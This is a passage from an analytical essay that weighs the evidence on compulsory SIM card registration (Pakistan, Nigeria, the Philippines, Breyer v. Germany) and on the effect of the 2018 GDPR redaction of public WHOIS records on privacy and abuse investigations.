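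GSMA represents nearly 800 mobile operators. Registration costs them money because they have to train sellers and store records, and they lose customers who can't or won't register. Registration also helps them sell services such as mobile money, which they can offer to customers they have identified. GSMA preferred to let customers register voluntarily in return for such services, which would have given its members the benefits without most of the costs.

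People with no such stake reached similar conclusions. In 2012, the European Commission asked member states for evidence that registration helped. Cecilia Malmström, then home affairs commissioner, said the replies contained none that would justify a common European rule. *Missed Connections*, Krishnakumar's legal study of the laws as they stood in December 2018, found that governments mostly offered anecdotes as evidence.

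So GSMA's statement was probably accurate, but it doesn't show that registration has no effect on crime. GSMA cited two studies: Jentzsch's, whose model measured phone subscriptions, and the 2006 survey, which compared OECD countries' policies. Neither tested whether crime fell. A lack of evidence counts against registration only if someone has looked for an effect in a way that would probably have found one. The civil liberties group Statewatch, in *UK*, took GSMA's finding as clear evidence that registration has no direct effect on crime, without establishing that anyone had done so.

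GSMA's claim about crime levels also does not show whether registers help detectives trace suspects. Governments have published very little from the case files that could answer that question.

### What happened when Europe kept call records

Economists eventually tested a related measure, data retention. A 2006 EU directive required phone and internet companies to keep traffic and location data (who contacted whom, when and from where) for six months to two years. Member states introduced the rule in different years, and several later cancelled it after court rulings. Maennig and Wilhelm (2023), in *Crime Prevention Effects of Data Retention Policies*, used these differences to study the rule's effect on recorded crime in 147 regions of 12 countries between 2000 and 2019.

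They used a method called difference-in-differences, measuring how much crime changed in regions where data retention had begun and subtracting the change over the same years in regions where it had not yet begun. The result is the estimated effect, provided that crime in both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. To check this, they looked for gaps between the groups before the law took effect and found none for total crime or property crime. The groups were already diverging on violent crime, so they did not interpret that result. They then compared regions that cancelled retention with regions that kept it.

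| Years since the change | All crime after introduction | Property crime after introduction | All crime after cancellation | Property crime after cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same year | −1.1%* | −0.9%* | +2.0% | +4.1% |
| 1 | −4.9% | −3.6%* | +4.1% | +8.3% |
| 2 | −8.3% | −8.2% | +4.3% | +8.9% |
| 3 | −9.7% | −7.3%* | +3.8%* | +9.6% |

\* Not statistically significant at the 5% level.

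Crime fell only from the second year, which is consistent with offenders learning about the policy gradually. It rose again where governments cancelled data retention, which makes coincidence less likely. In the University of Hamburg's *The Impact of Data Retention on Crime* (2026), Maennig attributes most of the effect to deterrence, because the share of crimes that police solved rose only slightly. He adds that the effect may fade as offenders adapt.

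These results are much better evidence than a single country's crime figures. In 2011, *Germany*, a report by the digital rights campaign EDRi, argued that data retention was unnecessary because German crime kept falling after the constitutional court struck down the retention law in March 2010. This argument has the same flaw as the one about extortion in Mexico. Crime could have been falling across Europe, and it might have fallen faster in Germany with retention.

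The Hamburg study is still far from conclusive. Governments changed the law for whole countries, but Maennig and Wilhelm calculated their margins of error as if each of the 147 regions were a separate case. With only 12 countries, the real uncertainty is probably larger. When they left out their adjustment for regional trends, the fall in total crime after three years shrank from 9.7% to 5.9%, and the fall after one year was no longer statistically significant. The property crime estimates are identical to four decimal places with and without that adjustment, which looks like a copying error. An 8% drop in all property crime also seems large for a measure that matters only when a phone or computer leaves a useful trail.

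The choice of method also made a big difference. Maennig and Wilhelm first used the conventional fixed-effects estimator and found that retention appeared to increase crime slightly. When countries adopt a law in different years, that estimator can use early adopters as a comparison group for late ones, and if the law's effect grows over time, its estimate can have the wrong sign. African countries also adopted registration in different years, and Jentzsch's study predates most of the work on this problem, so it would be worth re-running that analysis with a newer method.

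Even if the Hamburg result is right, it does not show that SIM registration reduces crime, because data retention records what a phone does, while registration records who bought the SIM. Customers do not have to do anything for retention to work, so nobody loses a line for lack of papers, and using a borrowed identity card does not evade it. Detectives can often identify the user of an anonymous phone from its location each night and the people it calls. Without call records, a name in a register does not show that the person called anyone.

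SIM registration and data retention can reinforce each other, since call records are more useful when each number is linked to a name. But governments have adopted them separately. Germany already required SIM registration when it introduced data retention in 2008, while the Czech Republic retained call data from 2005 but decided against SIM registration. The German change in the Hamburg data therefore reflects the effect of starting and ending data retention in a country that already required SIM registration.

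### Governments that said no

Britain considered registration more than once and decided against it each time. In July 2003, the year the first registration laws appeared elsewhere, a minister told parliament that there were no plans to change how companies sold prepaid phones, according to UK Parliament (2003). After the London bombings two years later, the government brought together police, intelligence agencies and phone companies to study registration. Their report is confidential, but the Home Office minister Lord West said in 2007 that it had concluded compulsory registration would bring investigators no significant new benefit and "would dilute the effectiveness of current self-registration schemes".

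People who register voluntarily generally have no reason to lie, so the police can put some trust in the names they find. If everyone has to register, people who want to hide will register under false names. These dilute the honest entries, and detectives can no longer tell which to believe. NORC suspected something similar about compulsory publication in WHOIS.

The government gave the same answer in 2016. According to UKPOL's *Viscount Waverley* (2016), Baroness Williams, another Home Office minister, added that laptops, computers and music players could also make calls or send messages. This implies that people could switch to those devices to avoid SIM registration. A third minister, David Hanson, said the government would want "firm evidence" that a scheme worked before legislating, according to Whittingdale in *Mobile Phones*.

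Some in British policing disagreed. Statewatch reports that in 2020 an official review of how police dealt with "county lines" drug gangs, which sell through dedicated phone numbers, said that anonymous SIMs enabled crime and asked the Home Office to commission a review of how criminals abused mobile phones.

Less is known about why other governments rejected registration. GSMA lists Canada, the Czech Republic, New Zealand and Romania among those that considered and rejected it. None had published a detailed assessment by 2013. GSMA cites reports that a key reason was the lack of evidence that registration would significantly help criminal investigations.

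Krishnakumar points out that the United States, Britain and Israel, all frequent targets of terrorist plots, still did not require prepaid SIM registration in December 2018. Their security services evidently thought they could manage without it, though they also have many other ways to identify a phone's user. A poorer police force might gain more from a list of names, but many poorer countries lacked a reliable national identity system, so their police had less reason to trust those names.

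## Fingerprints and national ID numbers in SIM registration, 2014 to 2024

Pakistan, one of the poorer countries that did have a national identity system, connected it to phone shops in 2014. Sellers could then check a customer's fingerprint against government records instead of judging an identity card by eye. By 2021, fourteen countries required fingerprints or other biometric data to register a SIM, according to Privacy International's *Timeline of SIM Card Registration Laws*. They included Bangladesh, China, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Tanzania.

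### What a match proves

In Pakistan, the customer goes to an operator's shop and gives a phone number and a national identity card number. The seller confirms that the operator's ownership record links the two, or updates the record, as GSMA's *The Promise of Biometric KYC and Remote Account Opening for Branchless Banking* describes. The customer then scans a fingerprint, which the shop sends with the card number to the National Database and Registration Authority (NADRA). NADRA compares the print with the one it holds for that card and replies while the customer waits. The line works only if the prints match, in which case the operator stores the customer's identity along with NADRA's approval.

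Some countries use simpler checks, which differ in what they prove. Ecuador compares the customer's details with its national register without taking a fingerprint. Nigeria took fingerprints for years but had no register to compare them with.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint taken, nothing to compare it with | Whose finger goes with this registration | That person's real name |
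| ID number and name compared with the national register | That a person with this number and name exists | Whether that person is the customer |
| Fingerprint or face compared with the record for that ID number | That the print or face fits that person's record | Whether the person was really there and knew what the check was for |

None of these checks shows who will use the line, since the customer can give the SIM to someone else afterwards. A match also repeats any mistake in the national register. If an official enrolled a man under a false name, his fingerprint will match that name at every later check.

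The GSMA considers real-time matching the most effective form of registration and the least open to identity fraud. It also warns that matching is expensive, needs a network connection in every shop and never works for 100% of customers. Some people will therefore fail the check even when they use their own fingerprint and ID card.

### Pakistan after the Peshawar attack

Pakistan had required paper registration of SIMs since 2008, but the records were unreliable. The fingerprint check introduced in mid-2014 applied only to new SIMs, so tens of millions of older lines kept their paper records. On 16 December 2014, Taliban gunmen killed about 150 people, most of them children, at a school in Peshawar.

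The paper register did not help investigators find the attackers, whose SIMs were registered to other people. A police official said that at least two of the SIMs found at the school were in the names of two people from Punjab province, who told the authorities that someone had misused their names (Shahzad, 2015, *Pakistan tightens cellphone control after Taliban massacre*). In The Washington Post's *Pakistanis face a deadline* (2015), officials instead said that all six attackers used phones registered to one woman with no obvious connection to them.

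The government then ordered existing customers to give a fingerprint or lose their lines. The campaign covered 103 million active SIMs and ended on 15 May 2015. Operators verified about 75.5 million of these SIMs and blocked about 27.5 million, according to the regulator's figures in the Express Tribune's *PTA blocks 27.5m SIM cards as biometric verification process ends* (2015). The regulator's annual report, summarised in Dunya News' *Pakistanis exchanged 393.1 bn SMS during FY2014-15*, gives much larger totals, apparently because it includes SIMs that nobody was using. It lists 215.4 million SIMs, of which 114.9 million matched 44.7 million identity cards. Operators blocked 98.3 million, but only 26.7 million of those were active.

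Near the end of the first 90 days, the technology news site ProPakistani reported that operators had blocked 16.7 million SIMs, about one in six of the lines under review, because the people named as their owners disowned them. One man at an Islamabad phone shop learned that he had six SIMs in his name, and told The Washington Post that friends had probably used his card number. Some people may have disowned lines that they had lent to a relative and no longer wanted to answer for. Even so, the blocked SIMs are strong evidence that the paper register was badly wrong and that matching removed a great many false entries.

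The campaign cost the phone companies about $60 million, including 80,000 fingerprint machines, according to ProPakistani. That is roughly 60 cents for each line in the campaign, not counting the hours customers spent in queues. GSMA says operators also put their other investments on hold. They lost customers too, at least on paper, as subscriptions fell from 139.9 million in June 2014 to 114.7 million a year later.

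The number of people who lost their only phone is harder to establish. GSMA thinks many of the blocked SIMs belonged to customers who had kept a different SIM, but that the short deadline probably disconnected some poor and vulnerable people. By April 2017, operators had restored 14.98 million of the 98.3 million blocked SIMs after their owners passed the check, according to Associated Press of Pakistan's *PTA verifies 147.34mn SIMs* (2017). That figure doesn't show how many people never came back because they had no identity card.

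In Pakistan, customers who passed the biometric check for SIM registration could also use it to open a mobile wallet, a simple payment account on the phone. The number of these accounts tripled to 15 million in 2015, and about half of the new ones used biometric verification, according to CGAP's *Unlocking Financial Inclusion Using Biometrically Verified SIMs*.

Pakistan's interior minister, Chaudhry Nisar Ali Khan, had promised lawmakers that the terrorists "will lose a big weapon". Four years later Raja Umar Khattab, a counter-terrorism police chief in Karachi, said that compulsory fingerprinting had significantly reduced serious crimes such as extortion and kidnapping. The Express Tribune's *How a gang duped the biometric system to get SIM cards* (2019) reports his claim but gives no figures for it. Even good figures would be hard to interpret, because Pakistan also began a military offensive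 against militants in June 2014. After the Peshawar attack it intensified the offensive, set up military courts for terrorism suspects and tightened its monitoring of money transfers. Any of these measures could have reduced kidnapping. The regulator sought an outside audit of the SIM campaign but had not released the results 18 months after the decision to hold one, according to ProPakistani.

At the same press conference, Khattab said that the terrorists who attacked the Chinese consulate had used SIMs registered to innocent people, and that police had found the same in several other terrorism cases. This was the same problem as in Peshawar, except that registering a SIM in a stranger's name now required the stranger's fingerprint as well as a card number. Khattab's officers had arrested seven members of a gang that allegedly registered SIMs this way with the help of phone company franchises,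 which took a commission. The police seized 1,000 fingerprints copied onto silicone.

Investigators later recovered over 6,000 silicone fingerprints and 7,000 illegally activated SIMs in Faisalabad, according to Biometric Update's *Arrests in Pakistan for fake fingerprint biometrics, NADRA breach alleged*. The regulator responded with a system, described in Pakistan Telecommunication Authority's *Biometric Verification*, that checks randomly chosen fingers. This makes a copy of one thumbprint less useful. But ProPakistani's *PTA Raids Franchises Selling Illegal SIMs in Rawalpindi, Wah, Hasan Abdal* (2024) reports that officers found 3,550 already activated SIMs and 11,000 digital fingerprints in raids on shops suspected of getting round that system too.

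These seizures are small compared with the more than 100 million verified lines, though the police presumably didn't find every gang. Most entries in the Pakistani register probably name the person whose fingerprint was scanned, but a terrorist cell needs only a few lines. Khattab said the gang charged criminals high prices, which suggests that fingerprint matching made anonymous SIMs scarcer. That might well deter a petty extortionist, but it is unlikely to stop someone planning an attack on a consulate.

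### Nigeria and the Philippines

Nigeria began collecting fingerprints before it had a way to verify them. Its original system, as GSMA described it in 2016, required a photograph, a fingerprint and identity papers, but operators did not check any of these against a national database. They also could not easily confirm where a customer lived, because Nigeria has no formal address system. A professional criminal could therefore register with forged papers if he was willing to give his own photograph and fingerprint. That record would help the police identify him only if they already had him as a suspect and could compare his prints.

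In April 2021, the Nigerian government approved a new system based on the National Identity Number, and it later barred lines that customers had not linked to an identity number. The identity number supplied the verified name that the fingerprint had lacked, but it also made phone service depend on enrolment in a second government register. *User Experiences with Third-Party SIM Cards and ID Registration* (Luhanga, Sowon and colleagues, 2023) reports that some Nigerians had avoided enrolling because they feared surveillance. A barred line could belong to a kidnapper, to someone who distrusted the government, or to someone who hadn't yet managed to enrol. The number of barred lines therefore shows how strictly the government enforced the rule, but very little about crime.

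The Philippines adopted SIM registration late, after years in which people could buy prepaid SIMs without giving a name. Congress ratified a bill in February 2022, but President Rodrigo Duterte vetoed it that April, apparently because legislators had extended it to social media accounts. His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., signed a SIM registration law on 10 October 2022. Marcos said it would give the police tools to solve crimes committed with SIMs and provide "a strong deterrence". A local cybersecurity group had objected in February that there was no proof of this, and GSMA had been making a similar point since 2013.

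Text message scams, one of the law's main targets, are hard to stop with any register, because a scammer needs each line only briefly and can pay other people to register it, as scammers in Singapore do. Even a fall in scam texts would not show that the law had deterred fraud, because the scammers might have moved to messaging apps.

### Lines in someone else's name

People who can't pass the check often use a SIM registered under the ID of someone who can. Luhanga and colleagues cite a survey of seven low- and middle-income countries, including Kenya, Mozambique and Nigeria, in which 18% of SIMs were registered under another person's ID. Most users of these SIMs had no ID of their own, but 17% of people with some form of ID also used one, so issuing more identity cards would not end the practice.

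To find out why, Luhanga and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Kenya and Tanzania in the summer of 2022. They deliberately recruited many users of borrowed lines, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how common borrowing is. Most borrowers had asked family or friends. Some had used a person's ID without permission, and some phone agents sold SIMs that they had registered with earlier customers' details. People usually borrowed because they had difficulty getting an ID, and most interviewees had needed more than one attempt to apply successfully. Others wanted anonymity or had misunderstood the rules. Many interviewees still supported registration because they hoped it would reduce mobile money fraud.

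Borrowing an ID to register a SIM is risky for both people. If the SIM breaks, the operator may refuse to replace it without the ID or fingerprint of the person who registered it, and the user may be unable to get at any savings in the attached mobile money account until that person turns up. The police may also come looking for the person who lent the ID. Roughly one line in five in those countries is registered to a real person other than its user, so the registration record can point investigators to the wrong person.

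Requiring a national ID for SIM registration can push people to get one. Tanzania made the national ID the only document it accepted for SIM registration in 2020, when just 24% of people had one, partly because demand was low. By the end of 2022, about 72% of adults had registered for an ID, and the SIM rule probably explains part of this increase. But the ID authority had made only 11.2 million cards for the 23 million people registered.

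Refugees are in a worse position because many cannot get a national ID at all. During Pakistan's campaign, Afghan refugees had to obtain a court affidavit promising to use their phones properly. The Washington Post spoke to Ghulam Rasool, a 24-year-old Afghan who had bought his SIM at a fruit market four years earlier and had to give up a number that hundreds of people knew. Bangladesh deliberately excluded Rohingya refugees in September 2017 by banning the sale of SIMs to them, citing security. The UN refugee agency has warned that displaced people who rely on borrowed SIMs may have to keep paying the owner for access.

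Women who borrow an identity to register often use their husband's. GSMA describes markets where a husband with identity papers registers a line for a wife who has none. He is then legally responsible for her calls, and she can't use mobile money in her own name. In Bangladesh, some users objected to registration because it identified their gender, which they feared could lead to harassment. Women with papers can have their identities misused. In November 2024, Pakistani authorities raided phone franchises suspected of taking fingerprints from poor women in the Orakzai district and issuing SIMs with them, according to CW Pakistan's *PTA and FIA Crack Down on Illegal SIM Issuance in Pakistan* (2024). These women may have become straw registrants without knowing it.

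Chad has a better compromise. Someone without identity papers can register a line in their own name if a person with papers vouches for them, and the operator records both names. The user is responsible for the line and can use payment services. The police get the names of the likely user and of someone who knows them, which is arguably more than they get when a husband registers his wife's line with his own fingerprint.

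Tanzania, by contrast, made it an offence to use a SIM that someone else had registered. In 2020, prosecutors charged the comedian Idris Sultan under these rules after he posted a video of himself laughing at an old photograph of the president. Because so many people use a relative's SIM, a government can use such an offence to prosecute many of the people it dislikes.

### Registers as targets

Indonesia began requiring an identity card to register a SIM in 2017. On 31 August 2022, a user called Bjorka posted on Breached Forums, offering what the post's title described as 1.3 billion Indonesian SIM registrations. The data included national identity numbers, phone numbers and the names of the phone companies, according to Privacy International.

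The figure of 1.3 billion comes from Bjorka and counts records, not victims. Indonesia has around 275 million people, so it would mean nearly five records per person, which is possible if the data included long-discarded SIMs or duplicate entries. Who lost the data is also still disputed. This matters for anyone designing a register, because poor security at a phone company calls for a different remedy from a leak at a government agency.

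The leak is harmful whatever the exact total, because a fraudster who phones a stranger and reads out their identity number sounds a lot like someone from a bank or a tax office. Someone had put Mexico's RENAUT register up for sale more than ten years earlier, with similar risks. After a leak, people can change their phone number, but changing a national identity number is much harder and changing a fingerprint is impossible.

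Matching could in principle make such leaks less damaging. GSMA points out that an operator that verifies a customer against a national register needs to keep only proof that the check succeeded, not copies of documents or fingerprints. But police want a name when they ask about a number, so operators usually keep that too. The national register also becomes a more attractive target. After the Faisalabad arrests, a senior Pakistani investigator said that NADRA had been hacked, then clarified that criminals had compromised its verification system. The distinction matters because criminals can use fake fingers to register extra SIMs, but a stolen copy of the database would expose the personal data of people across the country.

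Customer data can change hands through a company sale as well as through theft. In 2020, the Norwegian company Telenor cut off 6.3 million subscriptions in Myanmar after the authorities ordered customers to re-register. After the 2021 coup, Telenor agreed to sell its network there to M1 Group, and the sale would reportedly transfer customers' call records and location data. Campaigners feared that the new owner would give the data to the military government, which could then match it to the names and addresses that customers had given when they registered under the previous government.

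### Breyer v. Germany

Germany's register held much less data. From 2004, operators had to store each customer's phone number, name, address, date of birth and contract date, even for prepaid service. Patrick and Jonas Breyer, who campaigned against data retention, argued that the requirement violated their right to private life. The European Court of Human Rights rejected their argument by six votes to one in *Breyer v. Germany* (2020).

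The judges accepted that storing the data interfered with private life, but called the interference "of a rather limited nature". The register contained no record of calls, contacts or movements. The applicants had argued that there was no empirical evidence that registration reduced crime, and that anyone could evade it with a false name or a foreign SIM. The judges replied that registration greatly speeds up investigations and that a rule can be useful even if some people evade it. They also gave Germany some discretion because practice varied across Europe, where 15 of the 34 states surveyed required operators to store such data.

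This confidence in the register is hard to reconcile with the facts in the judgment. The European Court of Human Rights notes that the German parliament's papers for a 2016 amendment described false entries as a "mass phenomenon", and that many official requests had produced no useful information. Germany therefore started requiring an identity document. The judges were reviewing the law as it stood in 2008, when operators did not have to check identity documents, and they approved the register as a tool for tracing suspects even though German legislators had already concluded that it often failed.

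The argument relied heavily on the safeguards. Operators had to delete the data at the end of the calendar year after the one in which the contract ended. Only listed authorities could use the automated search system, and others had to ask in writing. An authority needed its own legal power to request data, in addition to the law that let operators release it. Germany's constitutional court had compared this arrangement to a double door. Authorities could retrieve only what they needed for their work and had to erase any data they did not need. The network regulator logged each automated search, and independent data protection officials could inspect the logs.

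Judge Ranzoni, who dissented, thought that these protections had little effect in practice. No judge had to approve a request, and the authority making it also decided whether it was lawful. The people concerned never learned of the request, so they could hardly complain. Officials could search with an incomplete name or number and get back a list of people whose details only resembled the suspect's. In 2015 automated searches covered 34.83 million sets of customer data, up from 26.62 million in 2008, and Ranzoni considered it unrealistic to expect data protection officials to review so many. The searches were also not limited to serious crime, since customs officers looking for undeclared work could use the system.

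Ranzoni also rejected the idea that a name and address reveal little, because they link every call or message to a person and the state collected them for exactly that purpose. Vermeulen (2020), a legal researcher at Ghent University, thought that the majority had chosen convenient precedents but was not wrong. That seems fair for the storage of a name and address. Ranzoni's case is stronger on access, because the majority relied on safeguards that nobody outside the requesting authority was likely to enforce in an ordinary search.

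The ruling gives much less support to registers like Pakistan's. The majority stressed how little data Germany stored, and distinguished the case from an earlier one in which British police had kept fingerprints and DNA indefinitely. India's Supreme Court had already ruled in 2018 that phone companies could record who their customers were, but that people should not have to let them check those details against Aadhaar, the national identity database, to get a SIM.

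## How data protection law closed the public WHOIS, 2018 to 2025

The judges in *Breyer* gave great weight to Germany's limits on who could search its phone register. Until May 2018, WHOIS had no such limits, and people could look up a registrant's details without saying who they were or why they wanted them. European data protection law ended this open access within about a week.

### Where WHOIS clashed with the law

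The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It protects information about people but not about companies, and it applies to registrars outside Europe that sell domains to people in Europe. ICANN's *Temporary Specification for gTLD Registration Data* (2018), the emergency rules written in response, lists the law's main principles, several of which were hard to reconcile with publishing registration data openly.

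Under the purpose limitation principle, a company may collect personal data only for stated purposes and may not use it in incompatible ways. A registrar needs a customer's address to run the account, but a WHOIS reader could use it to sell web design or to find a former partner. The data minimisation principle limits personal data to what the purpose requires. A technician who wants to report a fault needs a way to message the registrant but doesn't need a street address.

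Each use of personal data also needs a legal basis. For disclosure to outsiders, this is usually a "legitimate interest", which is valid only if the registrant's rights do not outweigh it. Nobody can make that comparison when the person looking up the data gives no name or reason. Consent is another possible basis, but ICANN's contract had made publication a condition of holding a domain, so registrants could not freely refuse unless they paid for a proxy.

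The EU had adopted the law in April 2016, with two years to prepare, and ICANN's board adopted the Temporary Specification on 17 May 2018, eight days before the deadline. Registrars still had to collect the same details from every registrant, but in public lookups they now had to replace the registrant's name, street, city, postcode and phone number with a phrase such as "REDACTED FOR PRIVACY", unless the registrant agreed to publication. The country, the state or province and any organisation name stayed public. Registrars had to replace the email address with a web form or a forwarding address that did not reveal it. Anyone who wanted the hidden details had to ask the registrar, which had to give "reasonable access" after weighing the requester's interests against the registrant's.

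Two further choices took redaction beyond what the law required. ICANN did not require registrars to distinguish companies from individuals, and it let them hide the details of customers anywhere in the world if they had a commercial or technical reason.

### Accuracy without complaints

The accuracy rules in the 2013 contract did not change, but outsiders could no longer see the registration details, so they had much less to report. In 2021 ICANN published its enforcement figures from before and after redaction.

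| | January 2017 to May 2018 | June 2018 to December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints received per month | 2,774 | 1,003 |
| Complaints closed as out of scope per month | 1,599 | 745 |
| Investigations opened per month | about 1,226 | about 142 |
| Investigations ending in suspension or cancellation of the domain | 79% | 69% |
| Investigations ending in corrected data | 15% | 26% |
| Public breach notices to registrars | 8 | 0 |

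Investigations fell by 88%, much more than complaints did, and by 2020 ICANN was opening only about 44 a month. Many of the remaining complaints came from people who thought the redacted details were missing by mistake. ICANN also began asking people who complained about hidden records to explain how they knew what the records contained. Part of the fall occurred because ICANN stopped issuing its own accuracy reports in June 2018. Those reports had led to some of the complaints, but ICANN does not say how many.

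These figures measure how much the records were policed, not how accurate they were. The hidden records may have become less accurate because nobody outside was checking them, or more accurate because registrants no longer had to lie to keep their home address from strangers. The outside check clearly collapsed. It had never been strong, as GAO's 2005 test showed, but in 2017 and early 2018 most of the complaints that ICANN took up ended with the domain suspended or cancelled.

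### How much disappeared

*From WHOIS to WHOWAS*, by Lu, Liu and colleagues, measured the redaction using 1.2 billion WHOIS records, covering 267 million domains, that a security company had collected in 2018 and 2019. There were too many records to read by hand, and registrars used different words for the same thing ("non-public data", "statutory masking enabled"), so the researchers relied on redacted records looking alike. For each registrar or registry, their software grouped similar records week by week and calculated the share that fitted no group. A high share meant that real names and addresses were still visible. Among European customers of GoDaddy, the largest registrar, the share fell from 89% in early April 2018 to 0.2% in August. The method correctly classified all 20 companies whose records the researchers had labelled by hand to test it.

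Of the 143 registrars and registries with many European customers, 124 (87%) were hiding those customers' details almost completely. Of these, 100 had done so before the law took effect, nearly all in the week after ICANN published its rules.

Many companies also hid the details of registrants outside Europe. Lu and colleagues found that 80 of the 124 companies did this, which is 65% of the total but 91% of the 88 companies with enough non-European records to check. Only 12% of the domains in the data belonged to European registrants, so most of the people whose details were hidden because of the European law were not European. One large registrar told the researchers that treating everyone alike was easier, especially with a week's notice, and that it expected other places to pass similar laws.

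Aaron, Chapin and colleagues (2021), in *WHOIS Contact Data Availability and Registrant Classification Study*, drew 3,000 generic domains at random in October 2020 and used archived records to see what WHOIS had shown for them before the 2018 restrictions. The share with an identifiable registrant had fallen from 75.7% to 13.5%. Registrars had redacted 57.3% of the records, and privacy or proxy services covered the other 29.2%. Even after checking the websites for the owners' names, the researchers could not identify who controlled 51.7% of the domains, up from 18% before the restrictions.

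They estimated that only about 11.5% of domains belonged to individuals whom the GDPR protects, so registrars had hidden roughly five times as much as the law required. This estimate is less certain than the count of redacted records because it depends on sorting registrants into people and companies. NORC had found that difficult even when the records were open, and a company's record may still name an employee. The study's funders included Facebook, Microsoft and DomainTools, which sells domain data, although the researchers say the funders did not influence the design or findings. The estimate also covers only what European law required, and people outside its protection may want their addresses hidden just as much.

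### What investigators lost

Phishers, like spammers, often buy domains in bulk, and investigators used WHOIS to find the rest of a batch. They took the name, email address or phone number from one bad domain's record and searched for other domains with the same details. This worked even if the name was invented, as long as the criminal had used it more than once, so a false record that could not identify a person could still be very useful for finding that person's other domains. When every record reads "REDACTED FOR PRIVACY", the search cannot distinguish those domains from unrelated ones.

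Researchers had relied on the same technique. Lu and colleagues reviewed 15 years of papers from five leading security and internet measurement conferences and found 51 that used domain WHOIS data. Of these, 35 needed at least one field that registrars now hide.

Two industry groups that fight online abuse, M3AAWG and APWG, surveyed investigators in 2018, when 327 people responded, and again in 2021. *ICANN, GDPR, and the WHOIS* (Weissinger, Piscitello and Wilson, 2021) reports the second survey, which drew 277 responses from mailing lists that reached an estimated 2,500 to 4,000 people. Of the respondents, 94% said that redaction made it harder to investigate links between domains and the people behind them, 71% said that dealing with a threat now took longer than they considered acceptable, and only 2% thought that ICANN's rules were working.

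People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, so the percentages probably overstate how many investigators had trouble. The share who said their ability to identify attackers had suffered rose from 73% to 89%, but the second sample had a much larger proportion of lawyers and trademark specialists, which makes the comparison less reliable. Still, the answers are consistent with how the work is done. Respondents who tried to identify people reported the most damage, and those who used only technical data, such as the date a domain was created, reported less.

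Redaction was also meant to let the public contact registrants without learning who they were. In *Domain Name Registration Data at the Crossroads*, Aaron (2020) ran five checks on each of 23 registrars, which together held more than two-thirds of generic domains. He checked whether the registrar's WHOIS service and its newer replacement, the Registration Data Access Protocol (RDAP), both worked, whether the registrar followed the Temporary Specification, whether users could always find a way to contact the registrant, and whether their messages arrived. Registrars failed 40% of the checks and had lesser problems in another 16%.

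i2Coalition, a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, replied that Aaron had invented expectations that appeared in no law or contract and then marked registrars against them. It also said that police still had verified channels for getting the data. The 40% is certainly hard to interpret, because it mixes hidden contact details with technical faults in a new service. On contact itself, Lu and colleagues offer a useful check. Of 73 registrars that had redacted their records properly, 52 offered a direct way to write to the registrant and 21 did not. When the researchers registered their own domains at 20 leading registrars that did offer one and sent themselves messages, the registrars forwarded them. So a technician could usually reach an owner, but not at every registrar.

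### Whether abuse rose

Many investigators believed that redaction had increased crime. In the 2021 survey, 49% said that malicious activity had grown as a result of ICANN's rules, 12% saw no change or a fall, and 38% could not tell. Weissinger and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether the rules caused the growth or abuse was rising everywhere anyway. Respondents can notice a rise in phishing from one year to the next, but they cannot know how much there would have been if WHOIS had stayed open.

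There are good reasons to expect some increase in harm. A phishing campaign makes most of its money in its first hours or days, and 83% of respondents said that malicious domains now took longer to deal with. A fraudulent page can catch more victims if it stays up for three days instead of three hours, and a count of phishing domains would not show this increase.

However, redaction did not make domains easier to buy. Before 2018, fraudsters could already invent a name or pay for a proxy, and nearly a quarter of domains had a privacy or proxy service. If few criminals feared exposure in WHOIS, hiding the records would not have encouraged many more. Most respondents who blocked malicious domains had found other data or methods. A quarter of all respondents said their ability to detect malicious activity had improved, while 41% said it had got worse.

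The surveys therefore support the claim that investigations became slower and harder, but they do not settle whether total spam and phishing rose. A better test would compare similar domains with and without redaction, as Liu and colleagues did when China began asking for documents. One candidate is the American ending .us, because US government policy has kept its records public since 2005. Lu and colleagues also identified eight registrars that hid only European customers' details. If redaction attracted criminals, abuse should have grown faster in .com than in .us, and faster at registrars that hid everyone's details than at those eight. Price differences would complicate the comparison, but it would still be much more informative than surveying investigators.

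### Who gained from redaction

The privacy case doesn't depend on how that test would turn out. Public WHOIS exposed honest people most, because fraudsters readily gave false details. Someone who ran a website criticising a government, or a support group for victims of domestic violence, had to publish an address, pay for a proxy, or lie and risk losing the domain. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had argued for more than a decade that open records helped stalkers and harassers. For most registrants the harm was smaller, mainly junk mail and sales calls, but tens of millions of people put up with it so that a much smaller number could look up records without requesting access.

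Publication is also hard to undo. Companies had been copying WHOIS for years, and Aaron and colleagues used those copies to see what records contained before 2018. An activist's address from 2015 may still be in a commercial archive, and changing the live register won't remove it.

Investigators mostly accept that individuals deserve this protection. Weissinger and colleagues asked ICANN to reopen only the records of companies and to give vetted investigators quick access to the rest under strict privacy controls. ICANN had promised similar "layered" access in 2018. If a vetted investigator could get a name within the hour, most of the conflict between privacy and security would disappear. The argument since 2018 has largely been about why this has not happened.

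### Asking the registrar

Under the Temporary Specification, each registrar decided for itself which requests to grant, and the reported results vary widely. AppDetex, a company that protects brands online, sent 243 requests to 68 registrars in January and February 2020 and received the data it asked for in 27% of cases, according to CircleID's *Consistency, Urgency, and Transparency Needed for Registrant Data Requests* (2020). Between September 2020 and February 2021, it sent more than 4,500 requests and received registrant data for 10% of them, as Weissinger and colleagues report. Sixty-one of the 182 registrars it wrote to never supplied any.

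By contrast, Tucows, one of the largest registrars, had disclosed data in about 61% of the 6,216 requests it had counted since 2018, according to Domain Brief's *Warum es kein einheitliches System für Domaindaten gibt*, an article in a German newsletter on the domain trade. In the first three months of 2026 it received 118 requests and granted 80%, its highest rate so far, its wholesale business reports (OpenSRS, 2026). Both companies have an interest in their own numbers, since AppDetex sold a tool for making requests and Tucows wanted to show that registrars could handle them without a central system. The quality of the requests probably matters too, as a trademark firm that sends thousands of similar letters is likely to fare worse than a police officer who explains one case.

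In 2020 an ICANN working group proposed a common procedure, the System for Standardized Access/Disclosure (SSAD). It would have accredited everyone who wanted data, and examined and answered their requests as well as passing them on. Cybersecurity requests could still have taken up to ten business days, but about 65% of the security experts in the 2021 survey said they needed an answer within one. In January 2022 ICANN estimated that the system could cost as much as $107 million a year to run. The board did not adopt it, and in February 2023 ordered a cheaper experiment to find out how many people would use such a system.

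### ICANN's request service

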